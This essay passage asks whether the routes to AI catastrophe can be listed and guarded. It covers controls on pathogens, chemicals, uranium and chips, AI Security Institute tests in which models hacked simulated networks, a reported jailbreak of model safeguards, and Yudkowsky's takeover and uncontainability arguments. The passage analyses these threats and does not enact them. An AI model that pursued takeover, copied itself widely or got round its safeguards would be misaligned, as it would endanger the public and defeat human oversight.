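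Whether better AI advice would help depends largely on why the others failed. If they lacked the hands-on skill that comes from years of laboratory work, it may not help them much, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model. But SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Developers can correct such errors in later models, and the models in the trial dated from mid-2025.

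AI companies report the biological abilities of newer models in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI among assessments in which models do well on knowledge tests, but warn that such scores may overestimate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory. Test scores and practical help already differed widely in 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet the novices in the trial who could consult o3 completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. Higher scores in a 2026 system card are therefore good evidence that the advice has improved, but only another trial could show how many more novices would succeed with it.

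Machines could eventually do some of the manual work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

### Toxic chemicals

The scarce input is harder to identify for chemical weapons. Chlorine can be used as a weapon, but it is also used to purify drinking water, and private companies all over the world hold large stocks of dangerous chemicals for ordinary purposes. The more specialised ingredients of nerve agents are scarcer and easier to monitor. Quantity is also an obstacle, because chemicals don't multiply as viruses do, and killing thousands of people takes a large amount and a way to spread it. Iraq's air force killed thousands in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, but it had a state's factories and aircraft.

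The main control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997 and binds every country except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by function and adds lists for inspectors. Its three schedules of toxic chemicals and their ingredients determine how much of each chemical a country may make, what the country must declare and which factories inspectors visit routinely. The ban itself rests on the *general purpose criterion*, which counts any chemical that can kill or injure through its action on the body as a weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine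 is on no schedule, and a waterworks may keep tanks of it, but an army that drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon. OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had done this.

The Novichok nerve agents show why the treaty needs the general rule. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, publicly revealed their existence in the early 1990s. Yet none of them was on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Member states agreed to add Novichok agents only in November 2019, the first time they had added any chemical to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020.

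The attack was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. But routine declarations and inspections follow the schedules, so for more than twenty years after Mirzayanov's disclosure no country had to declare whether it was making these agents. The amendment also left a gap. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

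The treaty also relies on governments, which must outlaw chemical weapons at home. International inspectors don't search for private groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made its own nerve agent in the 1990s.

### Uranium and plutonium

The case for guarding inputs is strongest for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, neither of which occurs in nature in usable form, and producing them takes industrial plants that few countries have. An AI system could explain the physics, but if Nielsen is right about Ted Taylor's readers, the shortage of material kept them from building a bomb.

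The world has more than a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium and several hundred tonnes of separated plutonium, by independent estimates. Nuclear-armed states hold nearly all of the uranium, and most of it is in Russia and the United States. A bomb takes only kilograms, so losing even a tiny fraction of the stock could be disastrous.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material through a system called *safeguards*. A government declares its material, and inspectors measure it, put seals and cameras on it, and compare what they find with the records. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The treaty doesn't require this of its five nuclear-armed members, and they and the other four nuclear-armed states keep their weapons material away from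 inspectors. Safeguards are therefore most complete in countries with little or no weapons-usable material. Most of that material is in the nuclear-armed states, and other countries have to trust those states' own guards and record-keeping. Guards have not prevented every theft, and police have seized small amounts of stolen weapons-usable material on several occasions since the early 1990s.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once concentrated on the sites that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, whose declared material they had been checking for years, also had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Checking every item on a declaration can show that the declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider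 access so that they can look for undeclared activity. Most countries have signed it.

Inspectors can also lose access they once had. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it had previously monitored.

### Lists of items and rules about function

A list is easy to apply. A customs officer can look up a chemical's name, and a computer can compare a DNA order with a database. But a list goes out of date when somebody makes something dangerous that isn't on it, and this happens faster when new things are easier to make. Only a few materials can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction, so the definition of them in the IAEA's 1956 statute still works. Chemists can invent new nerve agents, though it takes them years. Wittmann and colleagues produced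 tens of thousands of protein variants for a single study.

A rule based on function covers a new substance or organism as soon as someone makes it. It would apply to an unlisted nerve agent, or to mirror bacteria, which would not be on a list of natural pathogens. But applying the rule requires judging what the substance or organism does, or what its owner wants it for, which takes far more work than looking up a name.

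In July 2026 the US government replaced its rules on dangerous biological research. The old rules concentrated on specified pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent that could produce certain dangerous results. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes this as a shift from a mainly list-based model to one based on risk. The change creates more work for federally funded institutions, which must now review all their life sciences research, including projects that nobody had considered risky.

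The standard for screening DNA was due to change in the same direction on 13 October, when companies would have to detect sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days beforehand, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. The November policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining a list of dangerous sequences and an algorithm for identifying them.

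A rule about function can also fail because nobody checks whether people obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans any biological agent held in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. That wording covers pathogens nobody has yet made, but the treaty has no inspectors. In 1979, four years after the Soviet Union joined the convention, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant.

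## Access to infrastructure and computing power

A guard at a uranium store can weigh the uranium to check whether any is missing. Infrastructure is harder to guard because an attacker in another country can reach a power station's controls through software, without taking anything. Governments could count computer chips, but chips are an input to the AI system itself rather than to a weapon, so controlling them would affect everything an AI system might do, including a takeover in which nobody uses a weapon.

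### From an office network to physical damage

A company that supplies electricity or water usually runs an office network for email, bills and staff records, and another network for its *operational technology* (OT), the equipment and software that opens valves, runs pumps and switches circuits. An intruder in the office network can steal data and disrupt the business without being able to control the valves or pumps. In 2021, for example, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and many filling stations ran dry.

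To cause physical damage, an intruder usually has to get from the office network into the control system, learn how that particular plant works, and give commands that its safety devices won't override. The best-known successful attack used Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, to wreck about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. This attack still required specialist equipment and a person with access to the site. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry it in, knowingly or not, and according to press reports, the program's makers had tested it on centrifuges of the same type.

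The damage must also last to kill people on a large scale. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but staff went to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's electricity grid in 2017 and left parts of the island without power for months. Researchers estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths, though the loss of power was only one of the causes. No known cyberattack has killed thousands of people. To do so, an attack would probably have to break equipment that takes months to replace, or hit many places faster than crews could repair them.

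Water systems are often small and poorly defended. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* quotes an analyst at GDIT, a government contractor, on attacks on water systems across the American Midwest in the summer of 2026, which she said were attributed to Iran. Old control equipment often lacks the computing power to run modern security software. Automatically isolating a suspicious device, which is routine in an office, can also be dangerous in a waterworks because it might cut off the clean water. But an intruder who tampered with the treatment process would still have to get past the plant's alarms and its staff's water tests.

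Nuclear command systems are harder to reach. Nuclear-armed states keep their launch systems off the internet, and in the United States crews must verify a coded order before acting on it. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. An attacker who could not send a launch order might try to convince commanders that their country was under attack. In 1979 a training exercise loaded by mistake made American warning computers display a large Soviet missile strike. Officers discovered the error by checking other sensors, so a deliberate deception would have to fool several independent systems or the people who compare them.

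The separation between offices and machinery is weakening, partly because operators are connecting AI to their plants. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on an industrial security survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI to automate or control industrial processes. Of the systems already in operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to the controls, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26 per cent of respondents did not know whether theirs could. An intruder who took over such a connection might push a temperature or pressure beyond what the equipment can withstand. The survey's author recommends fixed limits between the AI and the controller, and human approval for any change that affects safety.

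### A short list of ways in

The ways into these networks are fairly easy to list. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Attackers exploited internet-facing software, tricked staff with false messages, misused valid accounts, or exploited remote-work services. The SANS survey found that the ways into industrial networks were largely the same in 2026 as in 2025. AI had mainly made attacks faster, more numerous and harder to notice.

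This supports people who think the routes can be listed, but a short list does not make infrastructure easy to guard. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, and an attacker can look for the worst-defended one. The same four weaknesses may exist at all of them, so a defender who knows the complete list could still have to fix them at every system. The situation is nearly the reverse for weapons materials, where an attacker may have a million plans but only three possible suppliers.

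Isolation from the internet is only partial protection. In the SANS survey, 24 per cent of respondents named portable media as a way in, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. These include the USB drives and engineers' laptops that carry updates into plants with no outside connection. Thirty per cent named a compromised supplier, up from 21 per cent. The figures are self-reported and concern entry rather than damage. "People on site" is also an imperfect barrier, since an employee or contractor can bring in an attacker's program without knowing it.

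The NCSC expects the attacks to become more frequent. Its *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed years of underinvestment for leaving old weaknesses that AI can uncover. ITPro adds that the likely attackers are Russia, China or other hostile states, which already have skilled hackers. AI would mostly save these states labour, but it might give a small group abilities it never had.

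### What AI systems have done on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much of an intrusion AI can carry out alone. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

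By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had put its count at two earlier that month. With only ten attempts per model, the difference between the two models is uncertain. The improvement in Mythos Preview is still notable because it came without a new model release.

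The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. The Decoder notes that earlier models got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the control system. Their failure was therefore weak evidence that they could not attack control systems.

Real networks have several protections that these simulations lacked. AISI gave the models a starting position inside the network, so they didn't have to break in. The simulations had no staff hunting for intruders and no defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A simulated plant also could not show how long a real one would take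 to repair.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI had spent five months preparing the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours.

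The two models found paths that the network's designers had not intended, which the earlier tests could not have shown so clearly. But a configuration error had put them further inside the network than AISI planned, although they had no passwords. They also ran without the safeguards that normally block help with attacks, and again nobody was defending the network. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the NCSC that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so a lack of realism does not always make a test too easy.

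### OpenAI's "Critical" classification

OpenAI had already announced, on 1 September, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level, the highest danger level in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, and a model that meets either one reaches this level. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working ways to exploit them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

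OpenAI's evidence included attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks. Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The companies may use "hardened" differently, and a model can meet OpenAI's threshold while failing against the best-defended systems.

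Neither company's published results show that Astra could cause lasting damage to a power station or waterworks. They do make a lack of intrusion skill a weak barrier to attackers, because a model can supply that skill cheaply to many people at once. AI agents have also broken into a real company's systems during a test, so the skill carries over from simulations to real systems. The better places to stop an attack on infrastructure are the later steps, where the attacker has to understand a particular plant, defeat its physical protections and do damage that crews cannot quickly reverse. AI may also help the attacker understand the plant, especially if the plant's manuals are on its office network.

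Developers can also restrict access to the model. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and trained the public version to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Refusals have been unreliable in the past. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to find a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several updates.

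### Tracking chips as governments track uranium

A more ambitious approach is to control the chips on which AI systems run. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare computing power to the uranium that governments learned to guard. They want governments to know where high-end AI chips are and to stop smugglers from supplying terrorist groups and small pariah states. Officials would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and the chips could report their location. They also want AI companies to protect their models from theft and to block malicious users, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

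Chip production is concentrated enough to make this plausible. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those that AI developers use. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they are enormous and can use as much electricity as a city. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI examined a large sample of AI supercomputers and found that about 75 per cent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China.

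Every AI-caused catastrophe requires an AI system, so the system is a cut set, meaning that blocking it blocks every route to catastrophe. Chips are also a cut set if nobody can train or run a dangerous system without chips that the defender controls. Computing power is the only physical input whose control also covers takeovers without violence and routes that nobody has listed. Guarding it therefore partly answers the objection that a clever system could avoid every guarded material.

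Chips are harder to control than uranium in other respects. Factories make them by the million for ordinary customers, and the same chips can serve a hospital, a film studio or someone planning an attack. An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium has good reason to ask why it is there, but one who finds a chip learns little about how it is used. Controlling chips therefore requires checking what large users do with them as well as counting them.

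Training a model also takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Companies use tens of thousands of chips or more to train the most advanced models. Training produces the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns, which can be stored in a file. Someone who has the file can run a copy on a far smaller machine. Controls on chips are therefore most effective before training is complete, and much less effective once other people obtain the weights.

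### How the controls leak

Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum of computing power for a given AI ability, and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance on language tasks had halved about every eight months. At that rate, training that once took 64,000 chips would take 8,000 of the same chips after two years and 1,000 after four.

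That pace may not apply to every kind of model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress depends on training at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If so, small groups would catch up more slowly than the average suggests. A limit based on the number of chips would still have to fall over time, which would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under supervision.

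Smuggling is another way around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That uncertainty is a problem for anyone who hopes to track chips as carefully as fissile material. A customer can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without moving them across a border. Governments may loosen the controls themselves. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, reversing an earlier restriction.

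China is a large state with its own chip industry, so its experience may not apply to the groups that most concern Hendrycks and colleagues. A terrorist group that obtained a thousand chips would still need electricity, cooling and engineers, and would have to hide a large building. Smuggling therefore weakens chip controls more against governments and large companies than against small groups.

Small groups have more to gain from weights that someone else has trained. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, and a 2024 RAND study identified 38 ways of attacking the systems that protect weights. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation of Astra during development and encryption of its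 saved versions. Such measures matter more as models get better at hacking, because a thief could use one model to help steal the next. Controls on computing power therefore depend partly on the same kind of software security that protects infrastructure.

Developers also publish weights deliberately. Anyone can download these *open-weight* models, and a user with enough skill can remove their safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the most advanced models. AISI reported in July that the gap in cyber abilities had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this narrowing did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a four-month lag held for cyber abilities, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026,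 would be available around January 2027.

After that, controlling chips could no longer keep the model from a determined user, but it could limit how many copies that user ran. One copy of a large model may need only a server with several high-end chips, whereas running thousands of copies at once would probably take a data centre. This limit could hinder an attack that depends on probing many networks at once, or an AI system trying to copy itself widely. It would do much less to stop a person who needs only advice from one copy.

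## The argument that a better planner finds unlisted routes

Controls on uranium, DNA orders and computer chips stop an attacker who needs those things and can't get around the controls. People who think no list of routes can be complete doubt that this would be true of a very capable attacker. Much of their argument comes from computer security, where defenders have tried for decades to list the ways an attacker can break into a system.

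### What computer security teaches about lists

A security specialist looks at an ordinary product and asks how somebody could misuse it. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) gives the example of a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company mailed the ants. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. When he read about a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. He argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how to make them fail, and that thinking about failure this way doesn't come naturally to most people.

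An engineer listing what could go wrong with an ant farm would probably think of leaks and dead ants. The engineer could easily leave out misuse, because nothing breaks when the company does what it promised for a customer with a bad purpose.

Gaps in a list also do more harm when there is an intelligent enemy. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* distinguishes programs that must survive random errors from those that must survive someone trying to make them fail in the worst way at the worst time. A fault missing from the list does harm only as often as it occurs if faults are random, but an enemy can look for it and use it every time. A list that covers 99 per cent of faults might therefore prevent nearly all accidents and still give little protection against an attack.

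Marcus Ranum, a security software developer, criticised "enumerating badness", or listing every known threat in order to block it, in his 2005 essay "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security", which SamT (2010) reposted in *Easy Read*. Ranum thought the practice had been reasonable when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and analysts counted hundreds of new threats a month. His own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, so he recommended listing those and refusing to run anything else. This would stop a new virus without anyone having to identify it.

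The new American rule for benchtop DNA machines works this way, generally allowing them to run only authorised jobs. Developers can also restrict an AI agent to a short list of permitted actions. But nobody could run a whole society on such a list, and an attacker may be able to do harm using only permitted actions, such as having the ant company post ants to a stranger.

Ranum also found a way to notice problems he had not predicted. The first version of his firewall searched its records for known warning signs. The second discarded every entry he knew to be harmless and showed him the rest, which revealed errors he would never have thought to look for. This works when normal activity is regular enough for unusual events to stand out, as it may be at a waterworks but probably isn't in a university biology department.

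According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse*, an attacker needs one path that works, while a defender has to block every path or decide which ones to protect less, knowing that the attacker will choose among those. Zeltser, in *Defenders Advantage*, points to an advantage for the defender, who can stop an intruder at any stage of an attack, while the intruder has to complete every stage. Zeltser quotes Richard Bejtlich, who called this "the intruder's dilemma" in 2009.

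In a fault tree, "or" joins the alternative routes and "and" joins the stages of each route, so an intruder needs only one route to work but must get through every stage of it. Suppose a route has six stages and he has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each one unnoticed. If the stages are independent, he gets through all six about 26 per cent of the time. If he can try ten such routes without penalty when he is noticed, his chance of succeeding at least once is about 95 per cent. The penalty for a failed attempt therefore matters a great deal. The police can arrest a human plotter after his first failure, but they may never find out who or what was behind a failed attempt over the internet.

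Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to judging defenders only by whether they have removed every flaw. They can also limit what intruders gain, and detect and remove them. This is good advice for a company, which can restore its computers after a break-in. It is less reassuring when the threat is a pathogen, because thousands of people could die before the response took effect.

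### Rich domains and the air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, developed a more general version of the argument. He calls any setting in which an agent pursues a goal a domain, whether it is a board game or the whole world. A domain is *rich*, relative to a particular intelligence, to the extent that:

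1. its search space is too large and irregular for that intelligence to search for all the best strategies, and
2. its known mechanics do not let that intelligence easily set absolute bounds, meaning proofs that some event cannot happen or that some goal is out of reach.

Richness is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is searching. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for an adult, who can learn the right reply to every move. Nobody can search all of chess, but its rules still exclude some moves, such as a bishop going from a white square to a black one.

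Yudkowsky considers a game between real people richer than the game its rules describe, because a player can also bribe the opponent or move a piece while nobody is looking. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on Arbital, a website that hosted many of his ideas, illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But if the player is a program that finds a way onto the internet, it could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the person in the face.

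An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. In the weak form, they can't predict which strategy the agent will choose, but they would see why it works if shown it. In the strong form, the agent uses facts they don't know, so they would not recognise the strategy as good even if they saw it in advance.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with an air conditioner. Someone in the tenth century who wanted to cool a house might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity could power a compressor.

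If an agent is only weakly uncontainable, a reviewer who sees its plan in time can stop it, and defenders can lengthen their lists by asking AI systems to search for routes. But if the agent is strongly uncontainable, the reviewer might read the whole plan and approve it.

Arbital notes that a system less competent than people overall could still be unpredictable, because it searches among strategies that people find hard to explore. Existing systems might therefore find some unlisted routes.

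Yudkowsky holds that almost all real-world problems are rich domains or could be, as far as people know. He would give nearly any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. He also offers the idea as a rule for designers, who should assume that a smarter system will exploit any loophole in their reasoning. That is sensible advice, but designers can follow it without predicting that the system will do so, just as an engineer can design a bridge to carry several times the expected traffic without predicting that much.

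### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A beginner playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. But the beginner can easily predict that Stockfish will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the same is true of AI. As systems become smarter, people get worse at predicting what they will do and better at predicting that they will reach their goals. On this view, being unable to name the route an AI system would take is no evidence that there isn't one.

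The prediction is safe in chess because programs have beaten humans for decades, from an equal starting position, in a game where winning is possible. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems defeating a society's defences, and the two sides would not start with equal resources. It also matters whether the position can be won. In tic-tac-toe, even the cleverest player in the world can't beat a competent child, because the child can always force a draw. The chess argument therefore applies only after someone has given a reason to think that a winning route exists.

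Yudkowsky tries to supply such a reason with his best-known scenario. *Contra EY*, a reply on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes his 2022 description, in which a powerful AI system uses online suppliers and an unwitting helper to start producing microscopic machines. The machines multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" because a smarter system could do at least as well as any plan he can think of. Blocking this route would therefore achieve little, since the system would have better plans.

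This reasoning works only if the named plan would succeed. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on machines that nobody has built, so it doesn't establish a minimum for what the system could do until someone shows that the machines are possible and that the system could make them. A plan that used existing technology would be better evidence, even if it killed far fewer people. Nintil observes that people often dismiss the risk because the scenarios contain science-fiction elements, such as advanced nanotechnology developed overnight. The essay includes stories about systems that lack some of those abilities but are still dangerous.

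### What the known rules exclude

People who want to guard a few physical inputs can agree that the world is too large to search exhaustively, but they argue that its known rules still rule out some outcomes. For example, no amount of planning will produce a nuclear bomb of any known type without fissile material.

Yudkowsky accepts some limits of this kind. He writes that chemists know the rules of their subject so precisely that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. The dispute is therefore about whether such limits rule out enough routes to catastrophe for the rest to be listed.

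The gold example shows how little a limit may rule out. Chemistry rules out one way of getting gold, but an agent that wants some can still buy it, steal it or persuade somebody to hand it over. Similarly, the fact that a nuclear bomb needs fissile material doesn't mean that killing thousands of people needs a nuclear bomb.

A better planner could also look for a way past the guards. In the earlier example, guarding three firms defeated a million plans, but only on the assumption that no plan could fool the guards. Yudkowsky calls human psychology a rich domain because it is complicated, partly unknown and has often turned out to have surprising weaknesses. This is a reason to trust controls that measure something, such as weighing uranium, more than controls that depend on whether a customer's story sounds right.

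Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, adding, "I speak as an expert in explosives." But the physicists building the bomb had good theoretical reasons to think it would work. Leahy's mistake therefore shows that an expert may apply the wrong theory, not that known limits are worthless.

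Yudkowsky also argues from history. People in the tenth century didn't know all the laws that mattered, and he asks why the present generation should be the first that does. He acknowledges some weak evidence on the other side. For example, if undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have reached Earth.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, separates the question of whether a dangerous route exists from the question of whether AI would find it. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could follow a simple recipe that would destroy the world. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, not on AI. Nielsen found that many people could not conceive of such a recipe, but quite a few scientists with a broad knowledge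 of technology thought one was plausible.

One objection is that so much destruction would take a vast amount of energy. Nielsen replies with the example of ice-nine, Kurt Vonnegut's fictional form of water that freezes any ordinary water it touches. A single crystal could freeze the oceans without a large source of energy. Some people reason that if ice-nine were possible, it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen answers that its absence shows only that it is unlikely to form by chance, not that nobody could design it.

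Nielsen also gives a real case. About 2.4 billion years ago, bacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which probably poisoned many other forms of life. They could do so much damage because they multiplied, although it happened very slowly. These examples show that the amount of energy an attacker has doesn't reliably limit the harm he can do. They don't show that there is a cheap way to destroy the world, and Nielsen accepts that AI might not find one even if it exists.

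### Whether planning can replace experiments and resources

*Contra EY* argues that even a brilliant system would need decades of trial and error before it could build anything like Yudkowsky's machines. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and another 23 passed before anyone mass-produced one. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first laboratory synthesis to mass production. An AI system would also depend on people during that time, because even highly automated factories make particular products and need workers to adjust the machines and bring in materials. The post estimates that a system would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead.

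These histories don't set a minimum time. The post counts 40 years from Einstein's work on relativity to the atomic bomb, but the first bomb exploded less than seven years after physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Intervals that start from the first relevant idea include long periods when nobody was trying or some other discovery was still missing.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) reports that they expect a superintelligence to run advanced simulations, learn more from existing data, design with large margins for error and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that these methods could greatly speed up research. But he doubts that they would make self-replicating microscopic factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately better than people.

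How much a system needs to experiment depends on the subject. Nielsen explains that nobody could work out from the laws of physics alone which molecules the human body uses, because that depends on accidents of evolution. Reasoning alone can discover much more where people already have an accurate theory. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, a method of exchanging secret messages, which he says was implicit in existing ideas about computing. If he is right, an unlisted route that runs through software could appear with very little warning. One that needs new biology would probably take longer and involve laboratory work that somebody might notice.

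Routes that use existing technology may need few experiments. *Contra EY* lists several that would suit an AI system that didn't care about its own survival, including convincing a government that a nuclear attack was coming. It dismisses them all on the grounds that either people could already do these things without AI, or the technology would take decades to develop. But a route that people could take but have chosen not to is still dangerous if AI makes it easier or if an AI system would choose it.

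The same list includes designing an extremely potent greenhouse gas and persuading people to manufacture it. The list was published three years before RAND's researchers reached a similar scenario and treated it as a surprise. A route can therefore be missing from the official lists even though somebody has already published it, and people who compile lists could find some of the missing entries by reading more widely.

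Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether intelligence outweighs other advantages. She points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Most human power, she argues, comes from accumulated and shared knowledge, so a system slightly smarter than one person should not be able to outdo a whole society. She adds that corporations already do things far beyond any individual's ability, and people have kept them more or less under control.

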